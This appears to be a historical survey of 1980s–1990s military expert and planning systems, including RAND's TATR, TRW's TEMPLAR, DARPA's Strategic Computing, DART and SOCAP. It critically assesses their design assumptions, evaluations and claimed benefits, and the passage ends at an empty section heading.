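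The 1982 version of the program printed a running commentary on its calculations, at a level of detail the user could set from 1 to 10, and could explain why it had ruled out a type of aircraft. Florman, Kipps and colleagues later built a general facility for showing why and how a ROSIE program had reached a conclusion, described in *An explanation facility for the ROSIE knowledge engineering language* (1986).

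TATR's builders divided its rules into three files, based on whether a targeteer should be able to change them. The tactical file contained the ratings, the definitions and the method for calculating lost sorties, and the builders expected users to leave it alone. The policy file contained orders from higher command that targeteers had no authority to change, such as rules of engagement and limits on how far certain aircraft could fly. The user file contained what targeteers could set freely, including the objective of the attack and the level of damage they wanted.

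This division of authority seems sensible, but it put the most debatable assumptions in the file that users were least likely to open. A targeteer could quickly ask for 90% damage, but he would have had to rewrite part of the program to rank airfields by sorties prevented per attacking aircraft. Users could choose to reduce sorties for days, suppress them for hours, or destroy a special capability of the airfield, but this choice was limited in practice because the researchers had put most of their work into the rules for reducing sorties. Keeping the policy file separate also depended on users' discipline, because the editing option gave them access to every set of rules in the program.

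TATR also assumed that planned attacks had succeeded unless someone entered a report, which then replaced the estimate. This made some sense because targeteers had to plan the next day's attacks before all of the current day's results were in, but it could remove a target from the next day's list. In one sample run, TATR recommended three targets at airfield 3 on the first day, projected the attack, and recommended nothing there on the second. If bad weather had cancelled the real attack and nobody had entered this, the program would still have recommended nothing there, even though the airfield was undamaged. A targeteer checking the list for bad recommendations would probably have missed the mistake because the airfield would not have been on it.

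### Limits of the prototype

TATR covered only airfields, so it could not advise a commander on whether to attack airfields or bridges. It compared several airfields, whereas AHAB helped plan a strike on a single one. TATR's airfield data came from an unclassified exercise database that the Air Force used for teaching. The weapons data were invented, and the damage calculation was far simpler than the Air Force's own, so the numbers in the sample lists are not reliable estimates of what a real attack would have needed.

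The strike packages also left out escorts and the aircraft that suppress air defences. By 1982, Callero and colleagues had worked out the logic for both and planned to include it in the next version. It was still missing in 1984, when they listed it as something the program would need before operational use. The omission could easily change the ranking, because a lightly defended airfield and a heavily defended one might need the same number of bombers but very different numbers of supporting aircraft.

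To become operational, TATR would also have needed connections to the Air Force's weaponeering programs and databases, along with more work on its rules. The 1984 report, the project's final documentation, described a prototype.

### The 1989 display experiment

*User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) tested how well Air Force targeteers understood an expert system that ranked airfields. The experiment used a simulated Target Prioritization Tool, not TATR. The tool was based on a design that the company PAR had developed for the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, and participants saw its output on printed pages in a notebook. Like TATR, it valued attacks by how many enemy sorties they would prevent, but it also divided this benefit by the number of friendly sorties needed, which the final version of TATR did not do.

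The researchers ran a pilot with four targeteers at Langley Air Force Base, then the experiment with eight at Shaw Air Force Base, who averaged 4.8 years' experience. The scenario was a war in central Europe with 16 enemy airbases, and the commander wanted local air superiority within three days. Each participant received the tool's recommendations for all three days and had to explain them by picking the factors that had put three airbases at the top and ranking the importance of the targets at each one.

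All eight heard an explanation of how the tool worked, and half also received a one-page summary of its steps. Separately, half got displays designed around the way targeteers think, with maps and a sheet for each airbase, while the other half got large tables that matched the tool's own calculations. Each combination therefore had only two people.

Participants with the summary identified 65% of the factors correctly, compared with 56% for those without it. They also ranked 59% of target pairs in the right order, compared with 49% for those without the summary and 50% expected from guessing. These differences were not statistically significant, even though the test treated every answer as independent when each person gave dozens. Tolcott and colleagues state in their abstract that users with the summary performed better, but eight participants are too few to show this. Performance did not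 differ consistently between the two kinds of display, and participants who had maps hardly looked at them.

The experiment also exposed a fault in the tool. It gave a high score to attacking aircraft in the open even when only one or two were there, and Tolcott and colleagues realised this only after they had scored the answers. This was probably because the formulas lowered the cost of an attack when fewer aircraft were exposed but kept the benefit at a fixed percentage of the airbase's sorties. TATR's cut-off of 15% was arbitrary, but at any sizeable airfield it would have excluded one or two aircraft. With these aircraft left out of the scoring, the participants with the summary got 64% of the pairs right and the others 55%.

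Participants only had to explain the tool's recommendations, so the study did not test whether the tool changed anyone's choice of targets. Their comments indicate that they typically worked out their own answer first, compared it with the tool's, and then wanted to know why the two differed. Some objected to using sorties prevented to rank targets. They would have immediately attacked command centres or aircraft in the open, even where the tool predicted that other targets would have more effect by the third day. TATR ranked airfields by the same measure, so its users would probably have raised some of the same objections. All the participants agreed that a targeteer should treat such a system's recommendations as one source of information among several.

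## Battle management expert systems, 1983–1994

In 1983 DARPA started Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme to advance chips, parallel computers and artificial intelligence together. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, puts the cost at more than $1 billion by 1993. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the technology broadly and let the uses follow. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, thought Washington would pay only for specific military systems, and Congress made the funding conditional on concrete objectives. The plan therefore promised the Army a robot reconnaissance vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a battle management system.

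Only the Navy's system was mainly for planning operations. According to a history by the Good Science Project, a science-policy group sympathetic to DARPA, it was meant to infer what enemy forces were doing, keep track of friendly ones, generate options for strikes and help write operations plans. Officers would question it in ordinary English, and it would explain its reasoning. DARPA estimated this would take about ten billion computing operations a second, ten to a hundred times the peak speed of computers at the time.

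DARPA soon split its battle management work into three projects: one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, one for the ships of a carrier battle group, and one for the Army, called AirLand Battle Management.

### The Pacific Fleet

At Pearl Harbor, the developers set up a test bed in a room near the operational headquarters. It received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Navy officers and technicians tried each version, and the developers revised the rules and displays in response. The computers arrived in 1985. In June 1986 the developers installed the first of five planned expert systems, which dealt with force requirements, and by the end of August they had shown it to DARPA and Navy leaders.

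According to the Good Science Project, by 1987 the system could do some tasks in as little as 90 minutes, down from 15 hours. The first expert system went into operation, helping the staff monitor ships across the Pacific, while the others stayed in testing. This is better evidence than Sowa's forecast for Korea, because the program was running on live data in a working headquarters. But 90 minutes was the best case, and the history does not specify which tasks were timed, how often, or by whom. It also gives no example of a commander who moved a ship or chose a plan because of the program. A staff could use the time saved to compare several plans in a day or to produce the same plan earlier.

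The carrier project grew out of work begun at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s. The Navy put a prototype on a ship in early 1986, and its use in fleet exercises persuaded the Navy that a modified version would be useful. The ship took an improved version on a six-month tour later that year, but it still could not keep up with events in real time. Most of the Carnegie Mellon researchers had no security clearances, so they worked with invented data and delivered a new version twice a year to see how it performed on real data.

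### TEMPLAR and the air tasking order

DARPA also funded TEMPLAR (Tactical Expert Mission Planner), which TRW built for the Air Force between 1985 and 1988. The company's final report, *Tactical Expert Mission Planner (TEMPLAR)* (Siska, Press and Lipinski, 1990), describes how officers at Ninth Air Force, whose planners served as the project's experts, wrote the air tasking order before TEMPLAR. They worked largely by hand, with only two spreadsheets for tracking sorties and planning tankers.

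TEMPLAR took its division of work between officer and program from KNOBS, MITRE's earlier mission planner. The officer planned by filling in forms, and the program could fill in fields too. It recorded who filled in each field and never changed an officer's entry. If he specified the aircraft for a mission, TEMPLAR treated the whole mission as his and filled in only the blanks. If it couldn't find values that fitted, it left his version alone and tried to draw up its own. He could ask it to complete a single field, a mission or the entire order, though the part that planned air refuelling worked only on the whole order.

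The most elaborate part of TEMPLAR assembled strike packages. It started with nominated targets that already had priorities and weapon options, then changed their order where one target threatened aircraft flying to another. For example, if an airbase was the top priority and a missile site in front of it was ranked fourth, TEMPLAR would plan the attack on the missile site first. If that attack was fixed for 07:30, TEMPLAR would schedule the attack on the airbase for after 07:30.

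For each target, TEMPLAR took the first weapon option that met all the constraints and looked for a nearby attack that could share the same tanker. It then added escorts and aircraft to attack air defences, plus a jamming aircraft if too few of those were available. It left out any support mission for which it could not find aircraft or fuel. TEMPLAR thus affected how much protection each strike had, though it did not choose the targets. An officer who accepted its plan without checking might have sent bombers out with less protection than he wanted.

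Copying experts also meant copying habits that made sense only for people working by hand. Ninth Air Force planners added a dummy reconnaissance mission to any package with enough spare fuel, because reconnaissance requests arrived late and the dummy reserved room at the tanker. They later replaced the dummies with real missions. TEMPLAR also added a reconnaissance mission whenever a package had enough spare fuel, whether or not anyone needed photographs of the area.

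TEMPLAR could explain how it had built its packages, but the explanation for a full tasking order ran to about 250 pages. Siska and colleagues expected users to pick out the details they cared about. The program checked what officers entered and flagged errors such as assigning a tanker as a fighter escort, but it gave no warning when a plan used more weapons than a base had. Siska and colleagues acknowledged that skilled planners still needed to review its plans thoroughly.

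They describe the program as almost 350,000 lines of Lisp, a programming language common in artificial intelligence. Their table gives a total of 336,288 lines, including 185,787 of operational Lisp code. Most of the rest was screen definitions generated by other software, map and form tools, and scenario data.

TRW installed one system at the Rome Air Development Center, which managed the contract, and another at the Air Force's Human Resources Laboratory. The third spent a year at Tactical Air Command headquarters and then moved to the headquarters of Ninth Air Force, an operational command. Siska and colleagues called the project a success because it showed that artificial intelligence could handle the full-scale problem of writing a tasking order.

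TEMPLAR went through technical tests in TRW's own laboratory, then a demonstration and acceptance test at Rome in October 1988. These showed that it had the functions in the contract. Siska and colleagues do not report any order that Ninth Air Force issued with its help, or any comparison with orders that planners wrote without it. They list how to evaluate such a system's performance as an unanswered question, though they thought evaluations should measure the officer and the program working together. The system's move to Ninth Air Force shows that a headquarters was willing to have it, but not that planners there used it.

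### Writing rules for the Army

In 1985 the Army's Communications-Electronics Command planned an expert system to help corps staffs write tactical plans. It had computer scientists but no tactical planners, so it recruited students at the Army War College. Back, Barbone and colleagues (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the second year of this work, in which eight lieutenant colonels took part. At first the officers had trouble seeing why they couldn't build the system in five months. By the end they thought eight to twelve years was reasonable.

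The finished program might need 20,000 to 50,000 rules, while a hand-built expert system might have twenty after its first year. Reaching even 20,000 in twelve years would require adding more than 1,600 rules a year.

The officers planned a corps offensive while a knowledge engineer kept asking them to justify each step. Choosing the zone in which one division would attack could lead to a long discussion. Experts leave out steps that seem obvious to them when explaining their reasoning, and may not be aware of taking them. Back and colleagues quote at length from Waterman and Jenkins, who had met the same problem with a program about terrorism. Asking terrorism experts to write down every rule they could think of had not worked. Discussing a real event with them and repeatedly asking the reasons for their views was more productive.

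The War College supplied a new group of students each year, and no group had to continue the previous group's work. This gave the engineers a wide range of opinions, but officers from different years had no occasion to settle their disagreements, so the engineers would presumably have had to settle them. The students thought that spelling out their reasoning improved their own analysis, a benefit that didn't depend on anyone finishing the program.

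### Testing the parts of AirLand Battle Management

AirLand Battle Management had a similar purpose, with the division as its first user. It consisted of two sets of tools. MET4 would analyse the terrain, the enemy and the state of friendly units, and FITE would use the results to develop, wargame and compare courses of action. Together they would fill in routine parts of a plan, detect some inconsistencies and suggest alternatives.

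The Army Research Institute carried out six assessments of an early version in 1992 and 1993. *Evaluation of the AirLand Battle Management Advanced Technology Demonstration Prototype Version 1.2* (Rappold and Flanagan, 1994), one of the resulting reports, notes that only the MET4 tools were ready to evaluate. The part that would have compared plans was still unavailable nine years after Strategic Computing began. For that report, one specialist watched a demonstration and rated the screens and controls against published design guidelines. The main fault was inconsistency, for instance in how the controls worked and how the program protected data.

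In another report from the same series, McKeown (1994) assessed a tool that proposed avenues of approach, the routes a force could take to its objective. The tool marked impassable areas and measured the gaps between them. A brigade needed a gap of at least three kilometres, though a user could relax this slightly. If the brigade didn't fit, the tool could look for separate routes for its battalions and average them. It then chose the route with the shortest travel time, using standard speeds for mechanised forces moving by day without opposition. The tool could therefore choose a route that would be slow if the enemy resisted.

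Six officers with experience of terrain analysis each heard a separate briefing on the method and filled in a questionnaire. They liked the idea but rated the terrain data borderline adequate and found that quirks of the algorithm produced poor routes. They also wanted the tool to account for unit boundaries and contaminated ground. Even with improvements, they would have treated its routes as suggestions to help them draw their own. McKeown concluded that the tool was not yet adequate for use.

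The same six officers judged 19 simpler terrain applications from colour prints of the screen. The institute used prints so that the officers' opinions of the rest of the system would not affect the ratings, but this meant that nobody tried using the applications. The officers found four usable, four unusable, and eleven in between (McKeown 1994). The four usable ones showed distance along a path, elevation at a point, bands of elevation, and how easily vehicles could cross the terrain. Three of these are simple measurements that an officer could check against a paper map.

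The most serious faults were in a tool that projected units' future strength. Flanagan (1994) reviewed it alone, with little documentation and no formal test. The developers took their loss tables from an Army field manual that covered only tanks, and only in defending or delaying missions. They applied the tank figures to helicopters, howitzers and armoured personnel carriers, and used the losses of a delaying force for an attacking one. The tool assumed that a unit in reserve burned as much fuel as one attacking, and that a unit with a quarter of its vehicles burned as much as one at full strength. It also applied a division's average casualty rate to every battalion, although the leading battalions in an attack would lose far more than the artillery or support units.

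It then combined these projections into a single score for combat effectiveness and passed that score to another tool, which calculated the ratio of friendly to enemy strength. Users could not adjust the score before the second tool used it. A commander shown only the final ratio would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on the assumption that helicopters would be lost at the same rate as tanks.

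### Free, structured and computer-supported planning

None of these assessments measured whether a computer helped anyone plan. *The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992) describes an earlier experiment at Fort Leavenworth in which the institute had tried to find out. Twenty-eight officers, nearly all majors or above, worked in teams of two. Each team had to choose between a northern and a southern course of action for a division's attack and justify the choice.

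| Condition | Teams | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 4 | Any procedure the team liked |
| Structured | 5 | Nine prescribed steps, with paper worksheets |
| Computer-supported | 5 | The same steps, with digital maps, a database and spreadsheets |

The researchers scored the justifications against a solution an expert panel had worked out beforehand. The experts preferred the southern plan because the northern one required a river crossing against an enemy force already dug in on the far side. A team could earn up to four points for recognising that force and three for recognising the crossing problem, so it could score well even if it picked the northern plan.

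The structured teams, using paper worksheets, and the computer-supported teams both followed the nine steps and wrote significantly better justifications than the free teams. These two groups did not differ significantly from each other in quality, time or workload. The computer eliminated arithmetic mistakes, whereas every structured team made at least one, according to the report's summary (its abstract says most did). With five teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the computer, and the officers had only about two hours to learn the software.

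Correct arithmetic probably made little difference because teams weren't choosing plans by their scores. The prescribed method had teams score each plan on several factors, weight the factors and add up the results. But 13 of the 14 teams reached a conclusion earlier than the Army's procedure called for. Although five later switched, Fallesen and colleagues thought teams adjusted the subjective scores to match the plan they preferred. The two plans differed little on the objective factors, and teams told them apart more successfully by looking for a reason one would fail, such as the river. In the JUDGE experiments, by contrast, the arithmetic had accounted for most of the gain.

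Fallesen and colleagues report that the findings contributed to revised Army guidance on staff procedures and to lessons for commanders in Desert Shield, the deployment that preceded the 1991 Gulf War.

### RAND's automated war games

The teams at Fort Leavenworth also had trouble predicting how a battle would unfold. RAND worked on this problem at the scale of a whole war for much of the 1980s. Its Strategy Assessment Center built a war game in which programs could replace human teams. Rule-based models simulated the decisions of the Soviet Union, the United States and other countries, and a combat model calculated the results. People could still play any of the main roles.

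At least one early part of the game used ROSIE, the language of RAND's airfield program TATR. That part was Schwabe and Jamison's 1982 model of how countries other than the superpowers would behave. RAND later developed a faster language, RAND-ABEL, whose rules still resembled English.

Automating the players let analysts replay the same war many times, changing one assumption at a time, such as whether an ally allowed the use of its bases. Human teams are too slow for this and rarely play the same way twice. The results depended on rules about how governments would behave in a war that had never happened, so nobody could test those rules directly. Analysts used the games to study strategies and forces in peacetime, so any influence on commanders would have come through those studies, well before a staff began to plan.

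### Why few of the systems lasted

Salisbury blames the technology, because expert systems worked in the setting they were built for but did not scale up or transfer to another. Saul Amarel, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1985, already doubted that a general-purpose system was feasible and turned the programme towards narrower military uses. The Army's projection tool was an extreme case, since a programmer had typed in the details of one scenario and the tool could not be used with any other. Narrowness alone did not make a system useless, though, since the Pacific Fleet's staff used its first expert system, which had a limited job.

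Slow hardware made some programs unpleasant or impractical to use. TEMPLAR ran on workstations that cost around $100,000 each, and it took about 30 seconds to zoom in on a map and another 30 to interpret a typed English sentence. In a 1988 demonstration, the Air Force's assistant for pilots needed 180 minutes of computing for 30 minutes of flight. Computers soon became much faster, but Salisbury notes that the extra power had not solved the underlying problems. Faster hardware would not have corrected errors such as applying tank losses to helicopters.

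TEMPLAR's poor fit with staff work explains more. Its contract excluded replanning, so officers could not move a tanker's refuelling area once planning had started, even though war plans change constantly. TRW never got proper electronic links to the Air Force's intelligence and tasking systems, and Siska and colleagues warned that staff might end up retyping the data by hand. TRW's developers had little access to Ninth Air Force's planners until late in the project, and may have rewritten as much as 60% of the software, partly because of what they learned. The Navy project's developers at Pearl Harbor had access to live data and working officers from the beginning. That looks like the most important difference between the two projects, although the Navy's task may also have been easier.

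Funding also fell. Congress cut the Pentagon's research budget at the end of 1985, which cost DARPA $47.5 million, and a law to balance the federal budget soon forced further cuts on the Pentagon. DARPA stopped mentioning Strategic Computing in its annual reports and testimony to Congress after 1988, and a new programme in high-performance computing replaced it. But budget cuts can't explain what happened to TEMPLAR, which the Air Force had already paid for and received. Siska and colleagues recommended that TEMPLAR's developers stay on after delivery to add rules, train planners and fix whatever broke under real workloads. They also warned that the Air Force would have to change its software support staff, because maintaining such a program required highly skilled programmers who understood its artificial intelligence techniques.

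## Crisis planning and the DART program, 1989–1996

As Strategic Computing wound down, DARPA and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory started a smaller programme on planning and scheduling, mainly for crises. *The ARPA-Rome Knowledge-Based Planning and Scheduling Initiative* (Cross and Owens, 1995) dates its founding to 1990 (DARPA was called ARPA from 1993 to 1996). *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) dates its research from 1989 to 1998 and puts its funding at about $66 million. The programme brought researchers together with military staffs and showed its results in a series of large demonstrations. The first, DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool), was used in a war within about a year. The second, SOCAP (System for Operations Crisis Action Planning), drafted courses of action.

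### What has to move, and when

Moving an armoured brigade to a threatened country within three weeks means getting several thousand people and their vehicles onto trains, ships and aircraft in a workable order. *Using Spoken Language to Facilitate Military Transportation Planning* (1991), by Bates, Ellard and colleagues, describes the file that planners used for this. Each record covers either a load of cargo or a unit, which can be a single person or larger than a battalion. The journey has three legs: from home to a port or airfield, from there to a port or airfield near the operation, and on to the destination. The record gives the means of transport and five dates, from the day the unit is ready to load to the day the commander needs it. One unclassified practice database held about 20,000 cargo records and 9,000 unit records.

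A movement plan is feasible if the available ships, aircraft and ports can meet its dates. In an invented example, ten ships carrying 4,000 tons each reach a port on day 15, and the port can unload 5,000 tons a day. Unloading all 40,000 tons will take until day 23. If the commander needs the cargo by day 20, the plan falls 15,000 tons short. Extra ships would not help, but sending five of the ten to a second port with the same capacity would get everything ashore by day 19.

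Planners already had simulations that could find such problems, but they were slow to use. The *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) reports that days often passed between running a simulation and correcting the plan. Creating or changing a movement plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for, so in a crisis planners usually adapted an existing plan for a hypothetical operation.

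### Editing and testing a plan

Planners using DART first selected the records they wanted to examine, such as every unit due to leave a certain port after day 10. Ready-made searches found common errors, such as dates in the wrong order or an aircraft assigned to carry cargo that could not go by air. Planners could then change one record or a whole group at once, for instance by sending every unit in the group through a different port.

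The planner then specified how many ships and aircraft of each type were available, what the ports could handle, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. A simulation called RAPIDSIM calculated when everything would arrive, and DART showed the results in graphs and tables. If the results showed units arriving late, the planner could change the plan or the transport and run the simulation again.

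The simulation's result depended on how accurately the planner had described the transport. Planners could also simplify the simulation by merging several real ports into one, which might have hidden a queue at an individual port.

DART's specification required that planners be able to edit a plan of about 7,000 records within six hours in a crisis, and that a crisis staff be able to analyse three courses of action within two hours. Berliner and colleagues do not report whether anyone met these requirements.

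### DART in the Gulf crisis

DART began as a research test bed. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US Transportation Command had to plan the movement of American forces to the Gulf for Operation Desert Shield, and its planners identified several urgent needs. Hedberg (2002) reports in *DART* that a team led by the company BBN compressed 18 months of development into ten weeks. The functional specification is dated 10 November 1990 and the first test report 16 November, which fits this account.

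The team installed DART at Transportation Command and US European Command about halfway through the six months of Desert Shield. Berliner and colleagues confirm that both commands used it that winter. Transportation Command and other joint commands later used it extensively in exercises, studies and crises. TATR's and TEMPLAR's developers had reported no comparable use of their systems.

There is much less evidence about what DART changed. Neither Berliner and colleagues nor Bates and colleagues name a unit that took a different route, or a plan that a commander dropped, because of DART.

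Accounts of the time DART saved also differ. Bates and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the workstations installed for DART had been credited with cutting routine plan analysis from three days to one. Their source was a personal communication from Edward Walker, who also worked at BBN. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Fikes and Garvey's 2020 history of DARPA's work in the field, says that feasibility estimates that had taken four days took hours with DART. Berliner and colleagues say that the time between running a simulation and changing the plan fell from days to minutes. All three claims could be true, because they describe different parts of the work. But none of the three accounts reports how many plans were timed, or a test of the old and new methods on the same plan.

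### How much of DART was artificial intelligence

Fikes and Garvey call DART the first major operational military deployment of AI. The Pacific Fleet's staff had been using an expert system since about 1987, so the claim depends on what counts as major and what counts as AI.

The developers built DART around a commercial Oracle database and added an editor, maps and graphs. RAPIDSIM was one of four transport simulations that planners had used before DART. Fikes and Garvey mention "intelligent, expert analysis routines". The closest match in Berliner and colleagues' description is probably the set of searches for errors, which the developers took from error reports in the military's existing planning system. The use of Lisp in DART's interface does not make the program AI.

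The function that most resembled AI planning was meant to write a complete movement plan from a list of major forces. In December 1992, nearly two years after the war, Berliner and colleagues still described it as not yet integrated. BBN was also working on spoken queries to the database, but in 1991 this was an early demonstration.

Berliner and colleagues wrote that the older planning systems lacked workstations, modern databases, open standards and graphical displays. They blamed the Pentagon's slow purchasing, because businesses and universities already had this technology. Most of DART's benefit in the Gulf crisis therefore probably came from ordinary computing. DARPA's AI programme deserves credit for getting that technology to the planners quickly, but DART's success is weak evidence that AI planning techniques worked.

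### The claim that DART repaid thirty years of research

DART is best known for the claim that it repaid 30 years of government investment in AI, which exists in at least two versions. According to Hedberg, Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, said that DART paid back all of DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. According to Tate, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, a US Department of Commerce report of August 1994, made the broader claim that DART repaid everything the US government had invested in AI research over 30 years.

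Tate gives no figures for the savings or the investment, and Hedberg relies on Reis's word. No audit of either version of the claim seems to be public. Fikes and Garvey, whose history celebrates DARPA's leadership in AI, had good reason to repeat it but mention only "significant savings".

A proper calculation of the saving would need an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART. Planners' time could not account for much of the saving, since freeing a hundred planners for six months would save only fifty person-years of work. Most of the saving would have to come from using fewer ships and aircraft, or using them better. DART also arrived about halfway through Desert Shield, so it could not have saved anything on forces that had already moved.

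The amount to be repaid is also uncertain, because it depends on how much of a mixed programme such as Strategic Computing counts as AI research. Without these figures, the claim is best treated as unverified, and one version of it came from the head of the agency that funded DART. Even if it were true, cheaper transport would not show that any commander had chosen a different plan.

### How SOCAP drafted a plan

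DART tested how forces would get to an operation, but staffs still had to decide which forces to send and what they would do. In *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2*, Skidmore writes that regional commanders' staffs built these plans by hand and that the military had no generative planner in operational use. Skidmore worked at Rome Laboratory, which was paying the research institute SRI International to build SOCAP.

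A generative planner starts with a goal, a description of the current situation and a library of actions, each listed with its preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and its effects. STRIPS, an early planner written for a robot in the late 1960s, looked for a sequence of actions that would turn the starting situation into the desired one. It assumed that nothing changed unless the robot changed it. Later planners used templates from human experts to break a large task into smaller and smaller ones, until each was an action that someone could carry out directly. With the templates, the program did not have to work out methods that experts already knew.

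SRI's planner SIPE-2 (System for Interactive Planning and Execution) worked in this second way. SRI had already applied it to problems such as scheduling a brewery's production line. For SOCAP, SRI added 50 to 100 military operations and about 1,200 facts, based on a teaching scenario from a joint staff college.

The main goal in the scenario was to protect a country from its neighbours. First, the user or the program chose a type of mission, such as a show of force or a full defence. SOCAP then created a separate goal for each enemy threat. Suppose, with invented details, that an enemy brigade threatens a town near the coast and the plan must counter it by day 20. SOCAP could break that goal down like this:

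| Goal or action | Precondition | Resource | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: counter the enemy brigade | An enemy unit threatens the town | A suitable friendly brigade | An action to defend the town and a goal to get the brigade there |
| Action: defend the town | The brigade is at the town | The brigade | The plan counters the threat |
| Goal: get the brigade to the town | The brigade is available | Transport | The three moves below |
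| Action: travel to the home port | The brigade is at its base | Trains | The brigade is at the home port |
| Action: sail | The brigade is at the home port | A ship | The brigade is at the foreign port |
| Action: drive inland | The brigade is at the foreign port | Trucks | The brigade is at the town |

Each move creates the precondition for the next, and the last puts the brigade in position to defend the town. SIPE-2 could leave the choice of ship open until other decisions had ruled out most of the candidates. It planned one level of detail at a time and checked for conflicts after each. If a second brigade needed the same ship, one brigade would have to sail later or use another ship. SIPE-2 also recorded why it had added each action, so if the foreign port closed, it could identify the moves that depended on the port and try to repair the plan.

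Unlike JUDGE, SOCAP could draft options, but only from the types of mission in its library. Users could make most of the choices themselves. But when choosing a brigade, for example, they saw only those that met the program's constraints, so they might never have considered one that the database wrongly marked as unavailable.

### What the demonstrations showed

In January 1992, SRI demonstrated SOCAP at US Central Command in Florida and at the Pentagon. SOCAP drafted a plan, a second program added supporting units and supplies, and DART tested whether the available transport could deliver them. SRI then showed how changing SOCAP's broader plan could solve transport problems that DART had found.

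Skidmore concluded that SOCAP had shown AI could speed up crisis planning and give commanders time to consider more courses of action. Bienkowski (1996), who led the project at SRI, wrote more cautiously in *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* that the demonstrations showed the feasibility of the approach "but not the operational effectiveness". Her conclusion fits the evidence better, because neither reports how long planning took or how SOCAP's plans compared with a staff's own.

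Both thought SIPE-2's step-by-step breakdown suited military planning, where each headquarters adds detail to the plan of the one above. They also praised its handling of constraints. Its main weakness was that it ignored the dates SOCAP attached to actions. In the example above, SIPE-2 could ensure that the brigade sailed before it drove inland, but not that the brigade reached the town by day 20. It could also report a conflict between two voyages by the same ship even if one ended before the other began.

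SIPE-2 also treated every constraint as absolute. If there were too few ships to meet every deadline, it could not relax the least important one. Because it created a goal for each threat and could not group threats, it might assign three separate units to three enemy battalions near the same crossroads when one brigade could have dealt with all of them.

SRI later connected SIPE-2 to a program that reasoned about time, and connected SOCAP to tools for choosing forces and predicting shortages. Bienkowski reported that by the end of the project the team had addressed all the problems on its early list except the grouping of goals. This was a serious gap for campaign design, because much of a commander's work is deciding where to concentrate forces.

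Some critics objected that people do not plan battles by breaking tasks down level by level, and that a program like SIPE-2 could not represent principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that they had overlooked SOCAP's most promising uses, which were preparing plans for feasibility tests, exploring what-if questions and handling tedious detail. This defence is reasonable, but it presents SOCAP more as an aid for the kind of work DART already supported than as a tool for designing campaigns.

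In its last experiment, SRI connected SOCAP to an air campaign planning tool and used SOCAP to turn air objectives into specific tasks. SOCAP ran automatically and returned alternatives for the user to choose from. If the user chose nothing, it used its default plan. If a choice conflicted with the consequences of earlier ones, SOCAP ignored it and displayed a warning. A user who missed the warning could have ended up with a task he had not chosen.

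Two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group, saw the combined system in March 1995. One of them, Colonel Bob Plebanek, found it useful to see how tasks depended on each other, but he had trouble following the planner's actions and was uncomfortable handing control to a "black box". He wanted to know the program's criteria and compare the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives. He thought software could help set the priority of tasks, which a low-ranking staff member judged subjectively at the time. SRI decided to work on the system's explanations before adding more knowledge to it. The targeteers in the 1989 display experiment had also wanted to know a program's reasons, though both cases involved only a few officers.

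### Feasibility and choice

Skidmore thought the military had not adopted generative planners partly because they were complex and slow, and partly because officers wanted to control the planning themselves. DART left officers in control, since they used it to answer a narrow question about a plan that people had written, and they could often see why a shipment would be late. SOCAP's choices were harder to check. Bienkowski noted that no available tool could evaluate the air plans it produced, and a simulation of shipping could not test whether a show of force would deter anyone.

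The rest of the programme had a similar result. According to Fikes and Garvey, its most directly usable products were for scheduling, especially the Barrel Allocator. Carnegie Mellon University developed this tool, and the Air Force used it to assign aircraft and crews to airlift missions. When there were too few aircraft, a planner could relax a less important requirement and see the resulting schedule.

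DART could have influenced the choice of aims, forces and targets, although it did not make those choices. If the available transport could not deliver a force on time, the commander might have to change his plan, revise his priorities or obtain more ships. A feasibility test could therefore rule out a course of action because of an assumption about port capacity that the commander never saw. Berliner and colleagues do not report that this happened during the Gulf crisis.

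## Tools for linking campaign objectives to targets, 1991–2008

DART helped planners check whether a force could arrive on time, but not what that force should attack or why. After the 1991 Gulf War, DARPA and the Air Force funded software that recorded a reason for every target. Planners used it to link each target to an air campaign objective, that objective to one of the theatre commander's, and the commander's objective to a national aim.

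### The target list for Desert Storm

Most Air Force officers in the 1980s thought of air power as support for a campaign on land or at sea. Reynolds writes in *Heart of the Storm* that they concentrated on missions a joint commander could allocate, such as close air support and refuelling. A smaller group thought about air campaigns with strategic aims of their own, and Colonel John Warden's 1988 book *The Air Campaign* reinforced their views.

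In August 1990 Warden planned an air campaign against Iraq, called Instant Thunder, with Checkmate, the Pentagon planning group whose officers later saw SOCAP. He pictured an enemy country as five rings: leadership, key production, infrastructure, population and fielded forces. In each ring, planners looked for centres of gravity, the points whose loss would seriously disrupt the enemy. The plan had 84 targets, and Warden expected the campaign to take about a week.

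General Charles Horner, who commanded the American air forces in the region, thought the plan put too little emphasis on the Iraqi army. He gave the planning to a group in Riyadh under Buster Glosson, which kept much of Warden's approach. By January 1991 the list had several hundred targets in twelve categories, including leadership, electricity, bridges and the Republican Guard.

The choice of targets therefore depended a good deal on which officers drew up the list and what they thought air power was for. Those officers could presumably explain most of their choices, but a different staff in the next crisis would have to start again. Even so, Warden's approach strongly influenced the Air Force officers who planned the later air operations in the Balkans, according to the introductory remarks in Davis's *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*.

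The tools that followed used a method called strategies-to-tasks, in which planners break national objectives down into military objectives and then into tasks. *On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, by Valente, Blythe and colleagues, gives an example that starts with national survival, then moves to defeating aggression, attaining air superiority, suppressing the enemy's ability to fly sorties, and finally destroying hardened facilities at key airbases. RAND's TATR had covered only the last two levels.

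### The Air Campaign Planning Tool

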